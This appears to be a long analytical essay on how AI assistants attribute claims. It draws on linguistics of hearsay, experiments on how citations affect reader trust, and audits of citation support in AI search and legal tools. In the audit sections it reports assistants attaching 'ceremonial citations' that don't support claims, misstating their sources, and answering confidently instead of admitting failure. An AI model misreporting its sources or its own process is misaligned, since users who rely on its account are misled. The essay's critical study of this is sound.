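Even speakers who aren't experts seem to need more than a reliable informant to make some statements. In another of Lackey's cases, a man hears from a neighbour who knows a great deal about fine dining that the food at a new restaurant is exquisite. He has never eaten there. When a friend asks where to take her boyfriend for Valentine's Day, he tells her, "The food at Quince is exquisite." The friend will naturally assume that he has tried it. Similarly, someone who says "The film is moving" gives the impression of having seen it.

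Simion explains this as an implicature, like the way "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do. "The food is exquisite" might mean that the speaker has tried it and likes it, that people generally consider it good, or both, and listeners normally assume that the speaker has tried it. The man has therefore implied that he likes the food himself, which he doesn't know. Simion says he could have avoided this by making clear that he was reporting what experts think. That would be more honest, but it replaces the original claim instead of just cancelling what it implies. "The film is moving, though I haven't seen it" still sounds odd, and most people would say "Everyone tells me the film is moving."

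An assistant has not watched the films or eaten at the restaurants it describes. A user who keeps this in mind will take "The film is moving" as a report of what viewers think. But the sentence doesn't show whether it reflects hundreds of reviews or one enthusiastic blog post, so the assistant should say whose opinion it is giving. It can support the claim "Most of the reviews I found describe the film as moving" because that claim is about texts it has read.

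In some settings, disclosing the source defeats the purpose of the statement. Lackey imagines a professor who writes in a reference that a student has very polished writing skills, although she has only a colleague's word for it. Simion notes that the professor can't fix this with a disclaimer, because a reference is supposed to contain her own judgement. A user who asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant usually doesn't need the assistant's own judgement, so a well-attributed second-hand opinion is enough.

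### Languages that mark hearsay

English speakers can leave out where they got their information, but some languages mark it in their grammar. *A reanalysis of Quechuan evidentials* gives three versions of "It is raining" in Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru. The ending *-mi* indicates that the speaker sees the rain, *-si* that someone told her about it, and *-chá* that she is conjecturing.

A speaker who uses the hearsay ending need not be committed to the claim and may even deny it, as Faller (2019) explains in *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives*. Faller concludes that such sentences are not assertions. Yet they can answer a question, and if nobody objects, the participants can then take the information for granted. On her account, the commitment belongs to a third party. Martínez Vera, in *Some remarks on illocutionary force and evidentiality*, traces this idea to the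 sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who presents a claim, and the principal, who is committed to it. They are usually the same person, but in hearsay they are different people.

Pancheva and Rudin, in *Speaker discourse roles and the discourse profile of reportative evidentials*, also distinguish what a hearsay sentence puts up for discussion from what it commits the speaker to, but they try to fit both into a single account of assertion. On either theory, an assistant can give a user a useful answer about the museum without vouching for it.

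A speaker who names a source can still show more or less commitment to the claim. Turkish has two past-tense endings, *-DI*, which usually suggests direct evidence or stronger commitment, and *-mIş*, which usually suggests hearsay or inference. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Every sentence named an outside source, so the speaker never had first-hand knowledge. Among answers that used one of the two endings, 68 percent had *-DI* when the source was trustworthy, compared with 52 percent when it was not. People evidently use the ending to show how much they trust their source, as well as where the information came from.

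Karakaş and Şimşek also gave a larger set of such sentences to ten open language models. Like people, Gemma-3-27B-IT used *-DI* less for untrustworthy sources (88.9 percent) than for trustworthy ones (98.5 percent), but it used this committed form far more than people did. Orbita-v0.1 shifted in the opposite direction, and several models rarely gave a usable answer. None of the ten was a leading system, so the results are limited evidence about the best current assistants. A similar test would be worth running in English, where an assistant could use the same "according to" for a museum's press release and an anonymous forum post.

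### Four ways to word the same answer

An assistant that has found the closure on the museum's website could word its answer in at least four ways. In the table, "the assistant" means whoever is responsible for what it says, which on some views is the provider.

| Wording | What it asserts | What else it conveys | Who answers for an error | Whether the assistant can cancel what it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
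| "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030." | The museum is closed until 2030. | The assistant has good, current grounds. | The assistant | Hardly, without weakening the claim |
| The same sentence, with a footnote linking to the museum's site | The museum is closed until 2030. | The linked page supports this, and the answer came from it. | The assistant, for the claim and the link; the museum too, if its page is wrong | Partly, by explaining what the link is for |
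| "According to the museum's site, it is closed until 2030." | The site gives this information. | The information is current and worth relying on. | The museum, if its site is wrong; the assistant, if it misreports the site or picks an outdated page | Yes, easily |
| "I checked the museum's site, and it is closed until 2030." | The museum is closed until 2030, and the assistant checked the site. | The site confirms the closure, and the check was recent and adequate. | The assistant, for both claims; the museum too, if its site is wrong | Yes, except for the claim to have checked, which it can only withdraw |

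A bare claim is the hardest to qualify. Grice's passer-by can mention the garage and admit that she has no idea whether it is open, but "The museum is closed, but I have no idea whether it is" sounds like a contradiction. So when an assistant makes a bare claim, the impression that it has good grounds is harder to cancel than an ordinary implicature. The assistant can still cancel a more specific impression, for example by adding that it is relying only on a press release from 2025.

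A footnote and a hearsay marker both point to somebody else, but they affect the claim differently. The Quechua ending lets speakers report a claim without vouching for it, while a footnote offers support for a claim the writer still asserts. If the museum turns out to be open, the assistant was wrong, and the link explains the mistake but doesn't make it someone else's. Scholars sometimes write "but see" or "for a different view" before a reference to show that it doesn't support the claim. A bare link has no room for such a note, and experiments are needed to establish how readers interpret it.

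"According to the museum's site" is the closest of the four to the hearsay ending. The assistant can add "but that page looks out of date" without contradicting itself. This wording would also satisfy Lackey's principle, since even Matilda may report what Nancy's analysis shows. But a user who asked whether she could visit on Monday will probably act on the reply. By offering the site's information as an answer, the assistant suggests that the information is good enough to act on, so it should mention any doubts it has.

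The fourth wording also makes a claim about what the assistant did. That claim can be false even if the building is closed, and the museum can't be blamed for the error. Finding out whether assistants make such claims falsely requires testing their behaviour. Compared with "according to the museum's site", the fourth wording adds only an assurance that the assistant was diligent, which the user usually can't verify.

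### What the source takes over

Naming the museum's site passes some of the responsibility to the museum. If its press release gives the wrong year, that is the museum's mistake, and the user can ask the museum about it. Naming a source also provides some of the help Nancy provides by joining Matilda in the room, since a user who wants the details can go to the people who have them. A web page is less helpful than Nancy because it covers only the questions its writers anticipated.

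The assistant remains responsible for choosing the source. One of Bird and Hills's witnesses, John Smythe, has to stand in for a sick colleague at the *Challenger* hearing. Smythe knows the cause of the disaster only from that colleague, but he can tell the committee that he has watched the colleague work on the question for weeks and that the colleague is impeccably thorough. An assistant can give users a little of this kind of support by saying that its source is the museum itself and giving the date of the page. Users still can't see which pages the system passed over, including any that contradict the one it chose.

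The assistant is also responsible for its paraphrases. The museum announced works due to last until 2030. "Closed until 2030" is a fair summary, but "It reopens in January 2030" is more precise than the announcement, and adding "according to the museum" would attribute to the museum something it never said. Dropping a word such as "due" can make a plan sound like a commitment. Quoting the sentence avoids these errors and shows the user how definite the museum was.

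Synthesis is the hardest part to attribute, because there may be no source that states the conclusion. If the assistant combines the press release with the page about the Maison Pompidou next door, it might write, "The only part of the Centre Pompidou you can visit in Paris on a Monday is the Maison Pompidou." One page supports the closure and the other the Monday opening, but neither supports "only", even if the sentence links to both. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews when it held Google responsible above all for statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. The scientist who announces that *q* can credit one team with the experiment and another with the proof, but she is responsible for combining them. An assistant can show which part is its own by attributing each finding separately and marking the conclusion as an inference: "The museum's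 site gives the main building as closed, and its visitor page lists the Maison Pompidou as open on Mondays, so that may be your only option there."

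## What readers take a cited answer to mean

Researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to links beside an AI answer. Most measure whether people trust the answer or adopt it as their own, which doesn't show what people think the assistant did. Someone might trust "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030" more with a link because she thinks the assistant read the page, because she trusts the museum, or because the answer looks more serious.

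### Links and trust

Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In March and April 2024 they recruited 4,927 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant read answers to nine search queries on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Google's AI wrote all the answers, and only the presentation differed between groups. One group of 785 people saw clickable links, and a comparison group of 814 saw the same text without them. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings.

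Links raised the average rating by 0.091 points, a small effect equivalent to one reader in eleven raising her rating by a point while the others keep theirs the same. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.121 points.

Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the links mattered. For seven of the queries, they made a second version of the answer with one link replaced, five times by a broken link and twice by a working link to an irrelevant page. Ratings fell by 0.021 points, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that links induce trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". That claim is stronger than the test supports, because any other links in the answer were left unchanged. For the two queries with irrelevant links, which most resemble ordinary bad citations, the margin of error was larger than the whole effect of having links.

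An accidental error in the materials gives some further support. Google's answer about fighting inflation included measures against *deflation* and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison because they had no valid version of it. But links significantly raised trust on only three topics, and inflation was one of them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five numbered citations. The citations linked to pages that a web search had found for the answer or, for other participants, to random pages from earlier participants' questions. People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 10, and one citation worked as well as five.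 They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

It is unclear how most participants would have noticed that a citation was random. Hovering over its number showed the web address, but people checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10 percent). The statistical test on the number of citations treated every rating as independent, though each person gave ten, so it overstates how certain the result is.

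Ding and colleagues found that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On that account, doubt leads to checking. But the correlation could also arise because checking leads to doubt, especially if the address that appears has nothing to do with the question.

### Sources that can correct an answer

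A link can also help a reader reject an answer if she opens it and finds that the page contradicts the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in another preregistered experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants answered obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an imaginary system called Theta. The response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The main measure was whether participants then gave the same answer as Theta.

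| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to agree with the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

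This result favors citations much more than the trust ratings do, but the sources were real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so they could correct Theta's mistakes. A link to a page with the Centre Pompidou's old hours would only confirm the error. Participants opened a source in only 28 percent of the cases where a wrong answer came with sources alone. If sources had an effect only when opened, agreement must have dropped by about 36 points in the cases where participants opened one to produce the overall fall of 10.

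In written comments, 45 participants said they went against Theta's answer when the pages contradicted it. Others seem to have taken the links as a mark of quality. One wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible." Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

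Readers can also catch an error without opening the sources. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at about half. Participants agreed with 70 percent of the inconsistent responses and 83 percent of the consistent ones. Because only three questions had inconsistent responses, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

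What an assistant shows as support also affects how readers judge its answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers drawn from a document: the most relevant passages, the complete PDF, and an explanation written by a language model. People accepted more answers, trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors when they saw the explanation. When they saw the passages, they accepted fewer answers than with the PDF alone and tended to be too sceptical. Participants didn't rate the explanation itself as any more trustworthy than the passages or the PDF, even though it increased their trust in the AI.

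### Expressions of doubt

Signs of doubt had a larger effect than links in Li and Aral's experiment. Participants who saw answers with some statements highlighted in colour gave ratings 0.157 points lower than the comparison group did. The abstract says the colours showed the AI's confidence in its conclusions. But participants read that green meant Google Search had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, so they were reacting to whether other pages backed a statement. Ratings were lowest when only orange appeared, 0.338 points below those for answers with both colours. Li and Aral didn't test whether the colours helped anyone tell good statements from bad ones.

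Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, studied doubt expressed in words. Their chatbot answered quiz questions with or without the opening "I'm not sure", and with a citation that either supported the answer or was plainly unrelated. Participants could press a button to view the source before deciding whether to adopt the answer. They viewed it 70 percent of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30 percent when it didn't. After viewing the source, they adopted 58 percent of the answers it matched and 16 percent of the answers it didn't.

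Sohn and colleagues argue from a workshop pilot that "I'm not sure" reduces adoption of a chatbot's answers mainly when the citation doesn't match. The pilot had only six participants, so its numbers are only suggestive. There were 60 trials in each condition, and when the chatbot used the phrase, participants adopted six fewer answers with mismatched citations and four fewer with matching ones. The claimed interaction therefore rests on a difference of two answers. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong by design, whether or not the citation matched, so participants who rejected an answer because of a bad citation were sometimes rejecting a correct one.

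A larger experiment was less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised test in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems and estimate numbers from images. The test compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. According to the summary, warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and measures that made the advice harder to use could reduce reliance on all advice without helping people tell good advice from bad.

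An assistant that opens every answer with "I'm not sure" would probably have the same problem. The phrase can help a reader decide which links to open only if it appears more often with weak answers, which depends on how accurately the system rates its own evidence.

### How often people open the links

People also open few links outside these experiments. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using current chatbots. Users paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Satisfaction ratings were still high, mostly above 4.0, including for systems with less accurate references, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The paper suggests that users treat chatbots as authoritative experts, but adds that this needs further study. Users may just have found the answers plausible.

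Browsing records show even lower rates for Google's AI Overviews. Campaign Asia's *1% click-through rate* reports figures from the Pew Research Center, which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a link inside it 1 percent of the time and on an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time. They clicked on an ordinary result 15 percent of the time when there was no summary. Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole drop.

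In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen describe a randomised experiment they ran in early 2026. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that either showed AI Overviews or hid them. AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent, and the links inside the overviews drew only about 8 percent of all clicks.

People say they click on links more often than the Pew analysis found. Reeves (2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey by the pollster Ipsos in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. In that survey, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 percent for a search with an AI Overview and 37 percent for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Ipsos carried out the survey for AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, which has an interest in showing that AI answers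 take readers away from its members but no obvious reason to inflate these figures. The survey and the Pew analysis cover different countries and count different things, but the gap between 34 percent and 1 percent probably also reflects the difference between what people say and what they do.

Readers who don't open a link don't necessarily trust the answer, since they may not care enough to check it. In the AOP survey, about a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need to when they completely distrusted it.

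### What the trust measures leave out

Li and Aral's five questions all concern the response. A reader can, without contradiction, rate an answer as accurate and trustworthy while thinking that the assistant knows nothing and that the museum's page is reliable. She can also distrust an answer even if she thinks the assistant checked the page diligently. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of labels that indicate how factual a chatbot's answer is, also covers whether people feel they have enough information and what impression they have of the chatbot. A person can have a favourable impression of a chatbot without believing that it read the page.

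Some evidence suggests that much of readers' trust in a cited answer comes from their trust in the source. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), Reeves reports more AOP results, from 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in the answer was above 90 percent when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25 percent when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10 percent when they completely distrusted it. A participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment said, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer."

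If readers generally think this way, a link works somewhat like "according to the museum's site", and readers accept the claim mainly on the museum's authority. That would weaken the charge that a cited answer presents the assistant as knowing something. But citing a respected newspaper may also make the assistant seem good at finding sources, so the same figures could reflect greater confidence in the assistant. Readers who don't open the link also still rely on the assistant to have reported the page correctly.

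### Whether people say that machines know or lie

Other experiments test directly whether people attribute mental states to a machine that makes a statement. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. When she was in fact there, 92 percent of participants judged that Ken had lied, both when he was human and when he was a robot. When she had left without Ken's knowledge, so that his statement was accidentally true, 75 percent still said that the human had lied and 64 percent that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the two about equally.

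Kneer also describes earlier work with Michael Stuart, in which people attributed knowledge to AI systems about as readily as to humans in stories about moral responsibility. Most participants declined the option to say that a system only "knew" something, in quotation marks.

These results count against the idea that ordinary people find it absurd for a machine to assert or know anything, but they don't show what people infer from a chatbot's answer. The hotel story says that Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can know or think. Both studies also predate ChatGPT, and today's users have seen chatbots make confident mistakes.

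Changing what people believe about a machine's mind also doesn't necessarily change how much they rely on it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. The 470 participants then rated how far the models have 40 mental capacities, including intentions and memory. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. In a second experiment, 604 people also answered factual questions with help from an assistant called Theta. The videos again changed their beliefs about the models but had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta overall. People who had seen the machine video did rely on it less, but only when its responses were inconsistent.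 Measuring trust or reliance is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they think the system can do.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say that someone knows something. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 Americans whether a man named Steve knew certain claims about climate change and astrophysics. The descriptions varied how confident Steve was, whether the claim was true and what support he had for it. The share of participants who said Steve knew the claim was about 42 percentage points lower when he was uncertain and about 18 points lower when the claim was false. The quality of his support changed the share by 5 points at most. When Steve was confident of a false claim, more than half the participants still said he knew it.

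If people judge assistants the same way, confident wording would do far more than good sources to make an assistant seem to know things. An unhedged answer without links might then give a stronger impression of knowledge than a cautious answer with a link to an excellent source. This is a guess, since Steve is a person and the descriptions stated how confident he was.

People can also say that a chatbot "knows" something without believing that it does. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, makes a similar point about consciousness: two people can attribute it to a chatbot in identical words when one is pretending and the other believes it. If Mallory is right that users treat chatbots as characters in a game of make-believe, many people who say "It knows the museum is closed" are describing the character.

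No participant in these experiments was shown a cited answer and then asked what they thought the assistant knew, had read or had checked. HERA's *NIHAI*, the page of a project on norms in human-AI conversation, lists several closely related studies that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and people, with papers still in preparation.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

An experiment could test the four wordings of the museum answer: the bare claim, the claim with a link, "according to the museum's site", and "I checked the museum's site". Each participant would see only one, so that nobody could work out the purpose by comparing them. The first question would be open, such as "How do you think the assistant produced this answer?", because asking directly about checking could suggest the idea to participants.

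Participants would then estimate separately how likely it is that the museum is closed, that its site lists it as closed, that the system retrieved the page before answering, and that it compared the page with anything else. The researchers could take the answers from real systems with complete logs and pay participants for accurate estimates. Payment would give participants a reason to judge what the system actually did instead of playing along with a character.

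Next, participants would learn that the museum is closed, as its site says, but that the system wrote the answer from memory and a separate program added the link afterwards. They would say whether the answer had misled them, and if so about what. Since the claim is true and the source supports it, any complaint would have to be about how the system produced the answer. Another group would learn instead that the system had read the page first, which would show how many people complain even when the answer did come from the source.

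Readers would also choose among four descriptions of the assistant: it knows that the museum is closed; it knows only what the site reports; it knows nothing and only passes on information; or it "knows" in a manner of speaking. Finally, they would say who is to blame if the museum turns out to be open.

The first view, that a fluent answer claims a standing the assistant lacks, predicts that many people would credit the assistant with knowledge or checking and feel misled when they learned about the added link. If the assistant claims nothing, as the second view holds, careful readers should not mind the added link and should direct any complaint to the museum or the company. The third view fits best if people credit the assistant with knowing what the page reports and object only when it hadn't read the page. The results would show what the assistant's answers lead people to believe, but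 not whether an assistant can really know or assert anything.

The experiment would need about 1,560 participants, roughly 390 for each of the four wordings, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of people who think the system read the page. That is less than a third of Li and Aral's sample. The later questions would require more participants, because people would be divided between the two explanations of the link.

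## Whether the cited sources support the answers

Since 2023, researchers have checked on a large scale whether the pages cited in AI answers contain the claims attached to them. Their headline figures range from one in nine claims being unsupported to nearly three in four answers having serious sourcing problems. The figures vary both because the assistants differ in quality and because the researchers counted different things.

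### Scoring an answer

A scorer first splits the answer into separate claims, since a page may support only part of a sentence. For example, "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030, but the Maison Pompidou next door is open on Mondays" contains two claims. The scorer then pairs each claim with its citations and judges whether someone who had only those pages could confirm the whole claim. The scorer does not judge whether the claim is true, so the tourism page's old timetable would count as full support for the claim that the Maison Pompidou is open on Mondays.

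Two measures summarise the results:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer makes four claims. The claim about the closure cites the museum's press release and a travel magazine, and both support it. The claim about the Maison Pompidou's Monday opening cites one source, which supports it. The claim about the cost of the works cites a page that doesn't mention cost, and the claim about ticket prices has no citation. Two of the four claims are fully supported, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75 percent. If the answer had cited only the press release, precision would be 100 percent and recall 25 percent, so reporting only one of the two figures can mislead.

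*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit, used human annotators to apply these measures to answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The averages were close to those in the example: citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Annotators tended to find the engines with less reliable citations more fluent and useful, though four engines are too few to establish a pattern. The results are dated. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot later that year.

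### Tracing an excerpt to its source

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports a test of whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave the tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts would have returned the original article in the first three results.

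The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 percent. Tools sometimes identified the right article without linking to it. Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

Except for Copilot, the tools also rarely indicated that they could not identify an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. According to TechSpot, Copilot declined 104 of its 200 queries and got 66 of the other 96 completely wrong. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but also made more errors, mainly because they gave definite wrong answers instead of declining.

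This task was unusual because the answer was the source itself. A tool that couldn't find the excerpt had nothing correct to cite, whereas a tool that answers an ordinary question can choose among many suitable pages. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary citations fail, and better evidence of what the tools did when they found nothing. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so declining to answer would often have been the right response.

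### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test closer to ordinary use, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, in 14 languages, to a shared set of 30 questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria, including whether its sources supported its claims.

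They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for both Copilot and Perplexity. These problems include missing links as well as unsupported claims, and about 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Gemini also made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources in 54 percent of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 percent. One Gemini answer, for example, said "according to CBC News" but linked to nothing from CBC, the Canadian broadcaster.

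The prompts may have encouraged Gemini to name the broadcaster as a source without linking to it. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini may have complied only in its wording. A user who asks a plain question might see less of this, but an assistant that names an unlinked source because someone asked for it is still a concern.

Gemini was about as accurate as its competitors. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers, although their rates of sourcing problems ranged from 15 to 72 percent. So an assistant can be much worse than another at showing where its claims come from without being noticeably less accurate.

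Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity, for example, listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes questions individual broadcasters added.

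The broadcasters have an interest in these results, since they want clearer attribution and more control over how AI companies use their work. But the BBC's own figures also show that the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51 percent in an earlier round, with answers from December 2024, to 37 percent, though the method changed somewhat. The EBU and BBC do not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026, and in July Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

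### Misgrounded citations in legal research

A legal argument takes its authority from the cases it cites, so each case has to support the exact point. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore scored legal research tools on both correctness and grounding. An answer is grounded if its key statements cite sources that support them, ungrounded if they lack citations, and *misgrounded* if they cite a source that doesn't support them. For example, a tool might state the deadline for an appeal correctly but cite a real case about something else. Magesh and colleagues count that as a hallucination, along with any answer that gets the law wrong. They think a misgrounded citation may be worse than an invented case, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, while a real case may pass a quick check.

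"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested tools that retrieve documents from professional legal databases on just over 200 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17 percent of answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33 percent. GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated in 43 percent. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations for Lexis+ AI, which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents.

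Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate, but more than 60 percent of its answers were refusals or had no grounding. Refusing reduces hallucinations without answering the question, though for a lawyer a refusal is much better than a bad citation. The tests were run in 2024 on early versions of these products.

### Google's AI Overviews

The most recent large audits concern AI Overviews, the feature at issue in the Munich case. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. About half concerned sport. The searches produced 7,583 overviews, and the researchers had Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, divide these into claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. It gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels:

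| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues treat the last three labels as failures. The unrounded shares for these labels add up to 11.0 percent, the "one in nine" that Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, brought to a wider public. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which they found too lenient.

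The true rate could still be lower. The researchers didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which account for about 14 percent of the citations. If those pages supported every claim marked incorrect or omitted in the overviews that cite them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather searches also inflate the measured rate, because a forecast page may have changed by the time the researchers saved it.

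On the other hand, the scoring was lenient in two ways. It accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. It also counted vague support as support. One example is a claim that the 2026 Oscars ceremony was due to end at around 10:30 pm. The claim passed, although the only page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony and no source gave an end time for 2026.

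In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues got a much worse result for the same product. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They used HallOumi, a program that checks whether a text supports a statement, to compare each cited statement in the overviews with its citations. It found support for 47.1 percent. Human coders who checked a sample of 100 statements found support more often than HallOumi did. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 percent. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

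A further 20.8 percent of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Of the overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, 17.6 percent had no citations at all, compared with 6.4 percent of those for low-risk questions.

Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. The model may have written largely from memory, with the citations added later, but this experiment can't show where the answers came from. Whatever the cause, a patient can't infer from well-supported citations that the advice is good, but can still use a link to check a particular statement.

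### Why the rates differ

For health searches alone, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 94.8 percent of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues put the figure at 56.7 percent. Google may have changed the system between April and September, but differences in method alone could explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, mostly from short searches, while the HealthBench questions in the other study averaged over 40 words. Agnoli and colleagues mention that Xu and colleagues' questions were simpler and that the scorer was different. They also compared each statement only with its own citations, which probably contributed to the gap. They note that the company Oumi, using the same scorer, found support for 67 percent of statements in AI Overviews on other subjects.

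The audits differ in several such choices:

| Audit | Unit | Compared with | If a claim has no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | Its own citations | Lowers recall |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Whole answer | The article the excerpt came from | Incomplete if the link is missing |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answer | The sources it gives | Can count as a sourcing problem |
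| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answer | The legal sources it cites | Incomplete, not a hallucination |
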